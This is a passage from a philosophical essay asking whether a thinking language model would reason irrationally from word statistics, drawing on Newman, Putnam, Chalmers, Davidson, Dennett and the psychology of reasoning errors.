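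An externalist could respond by changing what counts as background information. If k includes facts that the learner doesn't believe, such as the fact that most writers know their capitals, then word statistics do confirm claims about capitals and the model's inferences are correct. But this makes it too easy for an inference to be correct. The man in the earlier example knows that a lorry hoses his street before dawn, but still concludes from the wet tarmac every morning that it rained. If the lorry breaks down one night without his knowledge, the wet street is excellent evidence of rain, given the facts. His inference is now correct, although he is reasoning just as carelessly as before.

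Stoljar and Zhang don't specify whose information k is in their definition of a correct inference. If k consists of facts, R2 is probably false. If k is the learner's own information, R2 depends on whether a model has learned anything about the people who write. The lorry example suggests that the learner's own information is the better choice for a theory of rationality.

### Knowing only the structure

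The learner in the capital example already understood the question. It knew that there were ten cities and what it means for a city to be the capital. A learner that doesn't know what any word stands for can't begin the calculation, because it has no hypothesis h about Kigali to assign a probability to.

Bertrand Russell thought that people are in a similar position with respect to the physical world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Russell held in 1927 that people are directly aware only of their own percepts (what they see, hear and feel), that different percepts have different causes, and that the relations among percepts have the same structure as the relations among their causes. He concluded that science can discover how the external world is structured but not what has that structure. Applied to tokens instead of percepts, his view gives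 an optimistic account of a text-only learner, which would know how towns were arranged without knowing what towns were.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that knowledge of structure alone is hardly knowledge at all. Suppose all anyone knows about a spoon, a key and a candle is that some relation puts them in a line, with one before the other two and another before the last. In set theory, a relation is any collection of ordered pairs. Three objects make nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Six of these put the objects in a line, one for each order. One of the six consists of the pairs spoon–key, key–candle and spoon–candle, and it exists wherever the objects are. Such relations exist for any three objects, so someone who learns that some relation puts these three in a line learns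 only that there are three of them.

The map of twenty towns has the same problem. If we number the towns and twenty spoons from 1 to 20, and assign to each pair of spoons the distance between the towns with the same numbers, the spoons have the structure of the map. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in 1985, concluded that if Russell were right, the only thing left to discover would be how many things the world contains.

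Demopoulos and Friedman also considered theories that combine structure with observation. One way to state such a theory is to keep the words for things people can observe and replace the rest with "something". "Electrons leave tracks in the chamber" becomes "Some things stand in some relation to tracks in the chamber". Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Demopoulos and Friedman argued that this version of a theory is true as long as its observable predictions are true and the world contains enough things. A text-only learner observes only tokens. If all its other concepts were structural, its whole theory of the world would consist of predictions about which tokens follow which, plus the claim that at least a certain number of objects exist. This is a problem for the view that models learn about the world by finding the structure behind the text, because that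 structure would add almost nothing to next-token prediction.

Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had gone too far. He wrote that he had always assumed that percepts and physical things could be neighbours in space and time, and that people knew something about this relation beyond its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar repair, proposed by Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, which counts only natural or causally significant properties and relations. This would exclude the haphazard pairings of spoons, so finding that twenty things were arranged like the towns of Rwanda would be a real discovery. Votsis instead argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman never established that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most anyone can hope for.

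If Votsis is right, a text-only learner has less knowledge of the world than a human being, but the same sort of knowledge. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection, suitably generalised, challenges every causal theory of perception, that is, every theory on which seeing a tree means having an experience that the tree causes in the right way. This points towards a similar parity, because the objection then threatens people who can see trees as well as learners that have only text. Russell's repair, however, suits people better than it suits a network, because it relies on a relation between percepts and things that the perceiver already grasps. A text-only learner would need some grasp of how writers and their surroundings produce tokens, which is the background information it lacked in the first place.

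### Shuffling what the words stand for

Newman's objection concerned the claim that some relation with a certain structure exists. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from the 1970s and early 1980s, concerns whole sentences and what their words refer to. It applies even to a learner who knows exactly which sentences are true.

Suppose a world contains three objects: the city of Kigali, Lake Kivu on Rwanda's western border, and the volcano Karisimbi. The city is east of the volcano, which is east of the lake. Now suppose every object moves along one place, and each word applies to whatever has taken the place of its old object.

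| Expression | Usual reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Kigali" | the city | the lake |
| "Kivu" | the lake | the volcano |
| "Karisimbi" | the volcano | the city |
| "is a city" | the city | the lake |
| "is a lake" | the lake | the volcano |
| "is a volcano" | the volcano | the city |
| "lies east of" | city–lake, city–volcano, volcano–lake | lake–volcano, lake–city, city–volcano |

"Kigali is a city" is true on both the usual reading and the shuffled one, where "Kigali" refers to the lake and "is a city" applies to the lake. "Kigali lies east of Kivu" also stays true, because it is now about the lake and the volcano, and "lies east of" now applies to that pair. "Kivu is a city" is false on both readings. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and the same method works with three billion objects.

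So a learner could memorise every true sentence about Rwanda, and those sentences still wouldn't determine whether "Kigali" names a city or a lake. Adding more sentences doesn't help, even one like "'Kigali' refers to the city and not to the lake", because the shuffle can also change the meanings of "refers to", "city" and "lake".

Putnam also explained how the shuffled reading could go undetected even if things had been different. In any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In all other situations, they take meanings that make "A cat is on a mat" false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as before, although in many of them it is about cherries on trees.

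Putnam used the absurd conclusion that nobody can tell cats from cherries to argue against metaphysical realism, as PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that words correspond to a world whose nature doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis instead concluded that descriptions can fix what a new word refers to if the speaker already has a language whose words refer. A person who knows English can learn "Karisimbi" from the phrase "the highest volcano in Rwanda". But descriptions can't fix the reference of all words at once, because no words would be left to do the describing. A text-only learner seems to face this impossible task.

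According to van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Lewis's solution was that the world itself divides classes of things into natural and arbitrary ones, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. The shuffled "lies east of" is arbitrary, because the first thing is west of the second in two of its pairs and east of it in the other. If the naturalness of a class can help to fix reference without anyone needing to know about it, it should do the same for a language model, though it would not give the model reason to believe that writers are reliable.

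The permutation argument is a problem for humans too. According to *The Price of Inscrutability*, a generalised version of it would imply that a word could change its reference from one moment to the next. Inference requires words to keep the same reference. "Kigali is a capital, every capital is a city, so Kigali is a city" is invalid if "capital" changes its meaning between the first clause and the second. Since people do reason well with words, something besides the truth of sentences must determine what their words refer to, and causal contact with things is the usual candidate. To use Putnam's argument against models alone, a sceptic has to show that whatever fixes reference for people cannot fix it for a text-only learner.

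Relying on arguments of this kind also creates a problem for Stoljar and Zhang. Under R2, a thinking ChatGPT would have conclusion beliefs about the world. If it could not represent Kigali, it would have no such beliefs about the city and could not hold them irrationally. If it could represent Kigali, something would already connect its states to the city. One might expect that connection to bring some background information with it, although it may not, since people can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle while knowing nothing about how the name reached them. Still, R2 requires a narrow case, in which a model has beliefs about a city but has nothing that links the word to it.

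### Deciphering a script

People have sometimes learned to read scripts that nobody understood, which looks like a counterexample to all this. The best-known case is Linear B. Archaeologists found clay tablets in it on Crete and the Greek mainland, and for half a century nobody could read them. In the 1940s Alice Kober noticed groups of words that began alike and ended differently, which suggested that the language had grammatical endings. Michael Ventris extended her method and arranged the signs in a grid, where signs in the same row probably shared a consonant and signs in the same column a vowel. He based much of the grid on patterns in the tablets.

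At that stage Ventris knew something about structure in Russell's sense. He could say that two signs probably began with the same consonant, but not which consonant. He got further by guessing that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were Cretan place names, such as Knossos and Amnisos, and by borrowing a few sound values from a later script used on Cyprus. When he put these values into the grid, other words began to look like Greek, and in 1952 he announced that Greek was the language of the tablets. A newly excavated tablet soon supported his claim. It had pictures of tripods and jars beside words that, read with his values, were the Greek for tripods and for jars with three handles, four handles and none.

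Ventris relied heavily on word statistics, and the place names would not have helped him without the grid. But he also knew where the tablets had been found, what ancient towns were called and how Greek worked, none of which he learned from the tablets. Scholars lack such help with Linear A, an older Cretan script with many of the same signs. They can guess how many of its words sounded, but they don't know the language and still cannot read it. The comparison with language models is imperfect, since the surviving Linear A texts are few and short, while a language model has trillions of words to learn from.

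### Shut in a library

That difference disappears in a thought experiment where an adult is locked for years in an enormous library. All the books are in a language she has never encountered, and she has no pictures, no bilingual dictionaries and nobody to ask. Emily Bender proposed a version of this in 2023, set in the National Library of Thailand. Stevan Harnad had earlier asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

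*Language Models and Meaning* asks what such a reader would know if she became very good at predicting the next word. She might learn to continue a passage perfectly and still not know whether she was asking a question, signing a contract or saying hello. On this account, she also could not separate truths that depend on meaning, such as "A scalpel is a surgical instrument", from truths that depend on fact, such as "A scalpel is sharp", because both would just be likely strings. This claim may be too strong, since the books would probably mention blunt scalpels now and then but hardly ever scalpels that were not instruments. She could notice that one sentence had exceptions, but she would still not know that either was about a blade.

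She might do much better than this suggests if she did more than predict. She would learn the numerals from page numbers, and the names of the months from a table with twelve rows containing the numbers 31, 28, 31, 30 and so on. She would learn the words for hydrogen and helium from a long table in a chemistry textbook that listed 1.008 with one entry and 4.003 with the next. She could probably work out "water" from "hydrogen", and then "river" and "rain".

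In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues did something similar with a computer, matching English words with their translations in other languages without a dictionary or any translated text. Their program represented each word as a point in a space, based on the words that appeared near it, and then rotated one language's space until it lined up with the other's. Words were used in similar enough ways in the two languages that many lined up with their translations. Someone who could read English could then begin to read the other language.

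The reader in the library already knows what a month is and what hydrogen weighs, and a person using Conneau's program already understands English. In Lewis's terms, they are adding new words to a language whose words already refer to things. A network that started with no knowledge of the world would find the same table of twelve numbers and could learn to predict it perfectly, but it would have no knowledge of the year to compare the table with.

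## Does a language model infer from its training data?

The reader in the library knows what her evidence is. She can count how often one string follows another and draw conclusions from the totals. R2 depends on the assumption that a language model, if it thinks, reasons in much the same way. It would believe that "Kigali" usually follows "the capital of Rwanda is" and infer from this that Kigali is the capital. Word statistics did shape the model, but they can shape a belief without being a premise for it.

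### What causes a belief and what it is based on

A woman stuck on a crossword drinks a cup of coffee, looks again and sees that the answer is "heron". She would not have got it without the coffee, so the coffee is one cause of her belief. But her reason for the belief is that the clue asks for a wading bird in five letters. She would reconsider if she learned that she had misread the clue, but not if she learned that the coffee was decaffeinated. Philosophers say that her belief is based on the clue and that the coffee only helped to cause it.

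A person can also have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of something, from motivating reasons, which guide a person. Health is a good reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to placate her parents. A juror may hear excellent evidence that a defendant is guilty but base the belief on the defendant's tattoos instead.

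R2 requires word statistics to be the basis of a model's beliefs about the world, because Stoljar and Zhang judge an inference by the beliefs it starts from. Training does not guarantee this. Suppose "the capital of Rwanda is" appears 1,000 times in the training data and is followed by "Kigali" 710 times. The training program never calculates that total. It feeds the network the 1,000 passages at different times, mixed in with billions of others, and each passage changes the weights slightly. The model may end up giving "Kigali" a probability of about 0.71 without any part of the system needing a belief about how often the word followed the phrase.

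The network calculates the probability of 0.71 last, so any belief about Rwanda's capital that affected its answer would have to come earlier. Even if the probability is itself a belief about words, as a sceptic might argue, a model with that earlier belief would be going from a belief about a city to an expectation about a word, which is the reverse of what R2 describes. People do this in quizzes when they know the capital and so expect to see "Kigali" on the answer sheet.

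The weights could also store links between words that work as standing beliefs about tokens. A model probably uses something like these links to complete "Twinkle, twinkle". Whether it answers a question about Rwanda the same way depends on what happens inside the network.

A language model might also recite its training data rather than infer from it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a language model resembles Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead holds conversations by looking up stored replies, and the paper compares this to a student finding the answer key to a test online. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey reports that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. However, recitation would not make R2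 true in the way its defenders want, because a model that recites an answer, like a student who copies "Kigali" from the answer key, is not inferring anything from word statistics.

### What evolution leaves behind

A patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and turning it upside down makes it look like a dent. This makes sense in a world where light comes from above. In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens he had raised in cages lit from below still responded to shaded pictures as though the light came from above. They had apparently inherited the expectation.

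The usual explanation is that chickens' ancestors lived under the sun, and those that read shadows this way left more offspring. This statistical fact about its ancestors helps explain what a chicken expects. But the chicken has no beliefs about its ancestors' breeding success and doesn't use facts about it as premises when it sees something as a bump. It would be odd to argue that if chickens think, they must be irrational about bumps because facts about breeding don't support conclusions about shapes.

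Pretraining shapes a network much as natural selection shapes an animal. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, and the finished network reflects statistics that it may not represent anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because evolution mostly gives animals general expectations, while training also gives a network particular facts, such as the name of a capital. Animals usually learn particular facts, and people who learn them often have premises for them. Evolved expectations therefore show that statistics can produce an expectation without supplying a premise, but not that this happens in a language model.

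Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which applies to learning as well as evolution. Dretske illustrated it with a thermostat. When a room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. The cold is the triggering cause. The bending strip could have rung a bell instead, so the engineer's decision to wire it to the boiler is the structuring cause.

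A user's question triggers a language model's answer, and the training data shaped the network so that the question would have that effect. But something can shape how a system responds without being a premise the system reasons from. For example, a man whose teacher drilled him in his times tables can work out the price of seven tickets without reasoning from anything about the teacher.

### Tables and retinas

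When someone looks at a table, light from it forms an image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. If we treat the eye as a simple camera with the lens 17 millimetres from the retina, a table one metre wide and two metres away produces an image 8.5 millimetres wide. A table twice as wide and twice as far away produces one of the same width, so the visual system has to use other clues, such as the slightly different views from the two eyes, to tell the tables apart.

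The person looking believes that there is a table in front of her, not that there is an 8.5-millimetre image on her retina. People had beliefs about tables for thousands of years before Johannes Kepler worked out in 1604 that the eye forms an image there. One could argue, along the lines of the argument for R2, that people are irrational about tables because their premises are always about patterns of light on their retinas, and those premises don't support conclusions about tables. That argument fails because people don't have those premises.

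Philosophers distinguish what a person does from what a part of the person does, which they call subpersonal. Gottlieb and colleagues observe that seeing involves something like inference, because different scenes could send the same light to the eye, but that the early visual system does the inferring rather than the person. Similarly, part of a network might track which tokens tend to follow which, while the model as a whole has no beliefs about tokens.

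Gottlieb and colleagues use the distinction against people who are too impressed by language models. They argue that a model can write programs and play chess, and that these abilities may require inference somewhere, but it doesn't follow that the model itself makes the inference. They leave open whether "the model itself" means the underlying network or a single running copy of it.

A rough test of whether a belief belongs to a person is whether she can report it and put it to new uses. She can tell a friend how wide a table is and work out whether it will fit through the door, but she can do neither with the width of the table's image on her retina. By this test, a chatbot's beliefs, if it has any, are more likely to be about Rwanda than about tokens. It can tell a user that Kigali is the capital and plan a trip around that fact, but it has no count of how often "Kigali" followed a certain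 phrase in its training data. The test is far from conclusive, because people are often wrong about their own reasons and a chatbot's remarks about itself are even less trustworthy.

A sceptic may say that all of a language model's processing is subpersonal, like that of a visual system without a person who sees. This may be true, but it amounts to saying that the model doesn't think, and R2 starts from the supposition that it does.

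### What ties vision to tables

A better reply for the sceptic is that vision has been shaped by contact with the things people see. Eyes evolved among solid objects, and natural selection worked against animals that misjudged the edge of a cliff. Toddlers who misjudge where a table is walk into it. Light also travels from the table to the eye without anyone having to describe the table. Pretraining, by contrast, keeps whatever helps to predict text, including the writers' mistakes. On this view, people need no premises to believe what they see because contact with objects gives them a better basis for belief, which a language model lacks.

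According to some theories, we see because the brain predicts its sensory signals and reduces the errors in those predictions. Grzankowski says that even if these theories are right, seeing a cup is not "merely" error-minimising, because the person who sees the cup stands in a certain relation to it. He allows that predicting the next word might similarly be a way of understanding language, but he thinks Bender and Koller's octopus only predicts.

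Text connects a language model to the world less directly than light connects a person to it, but the connection exists. Many of the people who wrote about Kigali had been there or had consulted someone who had. Natural selection doesn't reward accuracy for its own sake either. It rewards having offspring, and people still see the Moon as larger near the horizon. But the sceptic is right that pretraining differs in one important way, because it cannot correct a mistake that all the writers share. A person who misjudges a cliff can fall even if everyone else misjudges it too.

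This difference doesn't show that R2 is true, though, because R2 is the claim that a model's premises don't support its conclusions. The reply about vision is that a model's beliefs lack the connection to the world that would make premises unnecessary. To conclude from this that the beliefs are irrational, the sceptic needs a new principle, perhaps that a belief is irrational unless it comes from good premises or from a faculty adapted to its subject. Stoljar and Zhang define rationality by the correctness of inferences, so their definition doesn't cover beliefs held without inference.

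### The redescription fallacy

People probably assume that a model's premises are always about tokens mainly because developers trained it to predict tokens. This is close to the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Millière and Buckner point out that such a model may learn to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems. Such abilities are sometimes predictable from the training data. For example, a model trained on thousands of records of chess games can be expected to produce plausible moves. But Millière and Buckner conclude that finding out what a model can do usually requires studying the trained model as well as the conditions of its training.

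Training a model on word statistics also doesn't show that its premises are about word statistics. Suppose a teacher gives a child a sweet for every word she reads correctly. The sweets explain how she learned to read, but when she reads a book about whales, she forms beliefs about whales, not sweets.

An argument that commits this fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Engineers design pocket calculators to do arithmetic, for example, and arithmetic is all they do. Stoljar and Zhang's argument as a whole doesn't commit the fallacy, because they suppose that ChatGPT thinks and then ask what its evidence would be. Millière and Buckner's criticism removes one reason for saying that this evidence consists only of facts about tokens, but it doesn't establish that a model has other evidence or that it has any beliefs about the world.

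Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, criticise a similar inference, from "this system is an X" to "this system is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a sceptic who adds that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. They reply that nobody has produced such an explanation. They also argue that if "everything a language model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute.

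The first reply is convincing, but the second is too hasty. A sceptic can ask why particular inputs produce particular outputs without taking a position on whether the model understands anything. If word frequencies alone explained this, we would have little reason left to think the model has beliefs about Rwanda.

Shanahan also holds that every prompt is a question about which words are likely to come next. If he is right, "Kigali" is an answer about words, and the model commits no use-mention fallacy because it draws no conclusion about the city. R2 requires a model that starts with words and ends up with beliefs about Rwanda. Shanahan's description still supports the view that language models don't think about Rwanda, but not on the grounds that they are irrational.

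### Other things a model might reason from

R2 concerns most of a model's inferences, not just those it might draw from token frequencies, and current models have other possible sources of evidence. In 2025, developers described some that go beyond text and human ratings. Google reported that the pretraining data for its Gemini 2.5 models included images, audio and video. OpenAI announced in April that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools. In January, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model partly by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems and programs that passed tests.

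| Possible evidence | Example of a premise | Does the use-mention charge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | "Kigali" usually follows "the capital of Rwanda is". | Yes |
| What the training sentences say | Rwanda's parliament meets in the capital. | No, if the model understands the sentences |
| The prompt | The user's train leaves at 9.40 and takes two hours. | No, if the model understands the prompt |
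| Human ratings | Raters prefer the answer "Kigali" to the answer "Nairobi". | Partly, because the premise is about both words and people |
| Images | The photograph shows a city on several hills. | No |
| Results from tools or program tests | The program failed its third test. | No |

The training sentences about Rwanda use the word "Kigali" to talk about a city. If a model takes in what these sentences mean, its premises are about Rwanda, and the charge does not apply. Even if a model takes in only strings, as sceptics will object, R2 allows it to have beliefs about Rwanda as conclusions, and a conclusion can become a premise of another inference. Suppose a model has concluded from word statistics alone that Kigali is the capital. It also believes that embassies are usually in capitals, so it infers that the French embassy in Rwanda is probably in Kigali. This second inference is correct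 by Stoljar and Zhang's definition because its premises confirm its conclusion, and the definition doesn't require the premises to be well founded.

This is a serious problem for R2. A gullible man who believes every rumour can still reason well from those rumours, and most of his inferences may be correct. A model with badly founded beliefs could do the same. Stoljar and Zhang could respond that rationality also requires well-founded premises, but then R1 would have to be true under that stricter definition.

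A prompt can also supply premises about the world. If it gives a train's departure time and the length of the journey, the user's arrival time follows from those facts. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that prompts can give a model beliefs, because its weights don't change during a conversation, but this doubt isn't about confusing words with things.

Developers use human ratings to adjust a model's weights, so the ratings, like token frequencies, can cause a model's beliefs without giving it any premises. If a model did reason from the ratings, its premises would be about what people prefer. Those premises would support a conclusion about Rwanda if the raters knew the country's geography, but they might only support the conclusion that people like a certain answer.

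Developers can also use the results of program tests to adjust the weights during training. But when a model runs a test during a task, the result becomes part of the text it is working on. An error message about line 12 is made of words, but it reports what happened when a computer ran the program. The model could infer from this that the program has a bug without confusing use and mention. The distinction between use and mention also matters less with computer code, since an unclosed bracket is a feature of a string of symbols and can also be what is wrong with the program. Tests have an advantage over ratings too, because a faulty program can fail even if everybody thinks it works. A web search is a less independent check, as it mostly returns more text by people.

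Images avoid the use-mention charge most clearly, since a photograph needn't contain any words. A photograph also depends on its subject in a way that a sentence does not. If Kigali has hills, they will show up in a photograph of the city even if the photographer believes it is flat.

The standard reply is that images also reach the model as numbers. A digital photograph is a long list of brightness values, usually between 0 and 255. A premise such as "the 4,012th value is 183" seems no more relevant to facts about hills than a premise about tokens is to facts about capitals. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that text-only models and models that also take images both process sequences of binary numbers. He adds that a powerful text-only model might do just as well with an image file translated into text.

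But everything people see reaches their brains as nerve impulses, and nobody concludes that people's premises are about nerve impulses. If a picture can still be evidence of hills after a computer has turned it into numbers, then turning a sentence about a city into numbers cannot stop it from being evidence of the city. The sceptic has to rely instead on how the picture and the sentence were produced, since the sentence, unlike the picture, depends on what its writer believed.

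### Pure thinkers

Chalmers mainly addresses the argument that language models don't genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the claim that a being can think only if it has, at some time, had the capacity to sense. As a counterexample, he proposes pure thinkers, beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything and have no mental imagery.

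The idea of a pure thinker, one that cannot sense anything, has a long history. In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully grown and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would affirm his own existence, though he knew nothing of his body. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers instead imagines an AI system that has no inputs or outputs and thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

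Chalmers argues that such a system seems conceivable, and that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers two possible reasons, that all concepts are partly made up of sensory experience and that all thoughts depend on relations to the thinker's surroundings. He finds weak versions of these claims plausible. The concept of red may well depend on the senses, and thinking about water may require some contact with water. But only the strong versions, which cover every concept and every thought, would rule out the arithmetician, and he thinks the evidence for those is poor.

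He calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. A critic could object to his appeal to what is conceivable, because people who think they are imagining a mathematician without senses may only be imagining a machine that calculates.

Pure thinkers would have a limited range of thoughts. They could suppose that something caused their thoughts, or that certain quantities in the outside world obeyed certain laws. They could not fully grasp what red is, and they probably could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect them to him.

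Chalmers therefore adds pure thinker/talkers, which can also understand and produce language. A thinker/talker that received enough sentences about Obama could begin to think about him, because its use of the name would trace back through other speakers to Obama. It could learn mathematical results and historical facts from what people told it, though this depends on which account of testimony is right. It could also notice patterns in the words it received, look for the best explanation of them, and so form theories about the world that produced those words.

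This last ability is the one relevant to R2. The thinker/talker reasons from premises about strings to conclusions about the world, which Chalmers treats as a way of forming reasonable theories. It can do this because it already has concepts such as cause and can weigh one explanation against another. A learner with only token frequencies would lack this background information.

Chalmers does not claim that language models can think. He says they are not much like his typical pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs. He also declines to call them pure thinker/talkers, which would depend on whether they can think, talk and understand. He leaves aside arguments that thought requires biology or consciousness, or that language models lack the intention to communicate. Stoljar and Zhang's argument doesn't depend on the premise he attacks, because a being without senses could still reason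 well from whatever evidence it had. Chalmers's thinker/talkers can reason from the start, whereas a language model would have to learn to reason in training.

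## Must a thinker be mostly rational?

According to R1, a language model that never learned to reason well would not think at all. Gottlieb and colleagues find only one argument for this claim in Stoljar and Zhang's article, a thought experiment about a supposed thinker who "in no case at all responds correctly to its evidence". None of this subject's premise beliefs entails or confirms any of its conclusion beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang hold that it would be better to assume that such a subject doesn't think than that it thinks and is that irrational.

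Even if they are right about this subject, R1 doesn't follow. Someone who gets a third of their inferences right is not rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, which requires most inferences to be correct, but is nothing like the subject in the thought experiment. The thought experiment supports only a weaker claim:

If something thinks, at least some of its inferences are correct.

Stoljar and Zhang could build their argument on this claim, but they would have to strengthen R2 so that it reads "if a language model thinks, it makes no correct inferences." A single correct inference would then refute them, such as using a belief about Rwanda's capital to work out where the French embassy probably is. To keep R2 as it stands, they need a reason to think that most of a thinker's inferences are correct. Philosophers usually look for one in the work of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

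### Charity and prediction

In the 1970s Davidson asked how one person could understand another without already knowing what the other's words meant or what the other believed. In one of his examples, two friends watch a ketch sail past and one of them admires the "yawl". Both kinds of boat have a tall mast with a shorter one behind it, so the speaker may have mistaken one for the other. But if the boat is close and his eyesight is good, he probably uses "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch. The friend picks the interpretation that gives the speaker a sensible belief about the boat.

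Davidson called this the principle of charity, and he thought interpreters had to follow it. An interpreter willing to attribute any number of false and contradictory beliefs to a speaker could make the speaker's words mean anything. He even questioned whether we can be sure that ancient people who thought the earth was flat, and knew nothing of the solar system, were thinking about the earth. Cappelen and Dever quote his conclusion that "belief is in its nature veridical", and explain that for Davidson error is possible only against a background of widespread success.

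Charity of this kind requires a thinker's beliefs to be mostly true, and ChatGPT would have plenty of true beliefs if it had beliefs at all. R1 instead concerns whether premises support conclusions, and a subject could have many true beliefs without good premises for them. Davidson also expected a person's beliefs to fit together and to make sense of the person's actions. That is closer to R1, but beliefs can fit together even when the evidence doesn't support them.

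In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, summarised on the website *Agents and Philosophy*, Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. One can reason from physical laws, from the system's design, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and is rational. A chess computer's opponent could in principle calculate its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but will do better to ask what move a sensible player who wanted to win would make. Dennett called this third strategy the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts has beliefs. Because the strategy assumes rationality, it would fail on a wildly irrational subject, and Dennett would then see no grounds for saying that the subject believed anything.

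The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that this makes ordinary mistakes hard to describe. Suppose a boy selling lemonade for 12 cents a glass takes a 25-cent coin and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. Asking what a rational seller would do doesn't help explain the 11 cents, but Stich thought the boy must have had some particular false belief, perhaps about subtraction or about the coins. Dennett replied that in such cases there may be no exact truth about what a person believes. Whoever is right, the boy is obviously thinking. The intentional stance works on him because he gets most other things right, so his case doesn't show whether someone who gets most things wrong is thinking.

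Gottlieb and colleagues note that Stoljar and Zhang also name Elisabeth Camp as a supporter of R1. Camp's 2009 paper *Putting Thoughts to Work* argues that a creature has concepts if it can recombine its ideas in many ways and think about the results when nothing around it prompts them. For example, someone who has seen a dog in a garden and a cat on a roof can wonder what would happen if the dog got onto the roof. This gives R1 some indirect support, because we would have little reason to say that a creature had thoughts if it could do nothing with them. But a terrible reasoner could also meet Camp's condition, since someone can imagine the dog on the roof and still draw absurd conclusions from it.

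### The mistakes people live with

Nobody is perfectly rational. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered what it would take to check that one's beliefs are consistent. A simple method is to write a table with a row for every combination of true and false. For 138 independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe, and everybody has far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak concluded that a believer has to make some of the inferences that its beliefs make appropriate, but need not make all of them.

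Cherniak's "some" is well short of the "most" in R1, but he was counting how many of the available inferences a subject makes, whereas Stoljar and Zhang count how many of the inferences it makes are correct. Someone who drew only three conclusions a day, all of them correct, would be rational by their definition but might make too few of the available inferences to satisfy Cherniak.

People also make inferences they shouldn't. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance is roughly 2 per cent. Nearly half the participants said 95 per cent,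 and only eleven gave the right answer.

Stich used findings like this to argue that people may reason by bad rules and still plainly have beliefs. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he suggested that we find people intelligible when they resemble us, whether or not they are rational. On that view, a doctor who makes the usual mistake about the test is easier to understand than a being who reasons flawlessly in an alien way.

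These results don't refute R1, partly because it requires a thinker to be rational only by and large, and the same doctors get most of their everyday inferences right. Cappelen and Dever remark that nobody took Kahneman and Tversky's research to show that people have no mental lives.

A less obvious reason is that Stoljar and Zhang's definition of a correct inference is lenient, requiring only that the premises make the conclusion more probable. A positive result raises the probability of the disease from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. By this definition, a doctor who concludes from this result that the patient has the disease has made a correct inference, although the patient is almost certainly healthy. The definition excludes only cruder mistakes, such as letting a wheel of fortune influence an estimate of African membership of the United Nations.

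This lenient standard makes R1 easier to defend against the psychologists but R2 harder to defend. A language model's inference from word statistics to the conclusion that Kigali is the capital of Rwanda would be correct if the statistics made that conclusion even slightly more probable, given the model's background information. Stoljar and Zhang could instead require premises that make the conclusion reasonable to believe, but they would then have to count many more human inferences as mistakes, which would make R1 less secure.

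### The argument from irrationality

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that bad reasoning, which R1 treats as a sign that something isn't thinking, in fact guarantees that it is. They call their argument the argument from irrationality:

I1. If a subject is being irrational during some period, it is making incorrect inferences during that period.

I2. If it is making incorrect inferences, it is making inferences.

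I3. If it is making inferences, it is thinking.

Therefore, if a subject is being irrational during some period, it is thinking during that period.

They call the conclusion Irrational-Think. They state it in terms of a period of time because thinking takes time. If a person is irrational in general, it follows only that they can think, not that they are thinking now, since they may be asleep.

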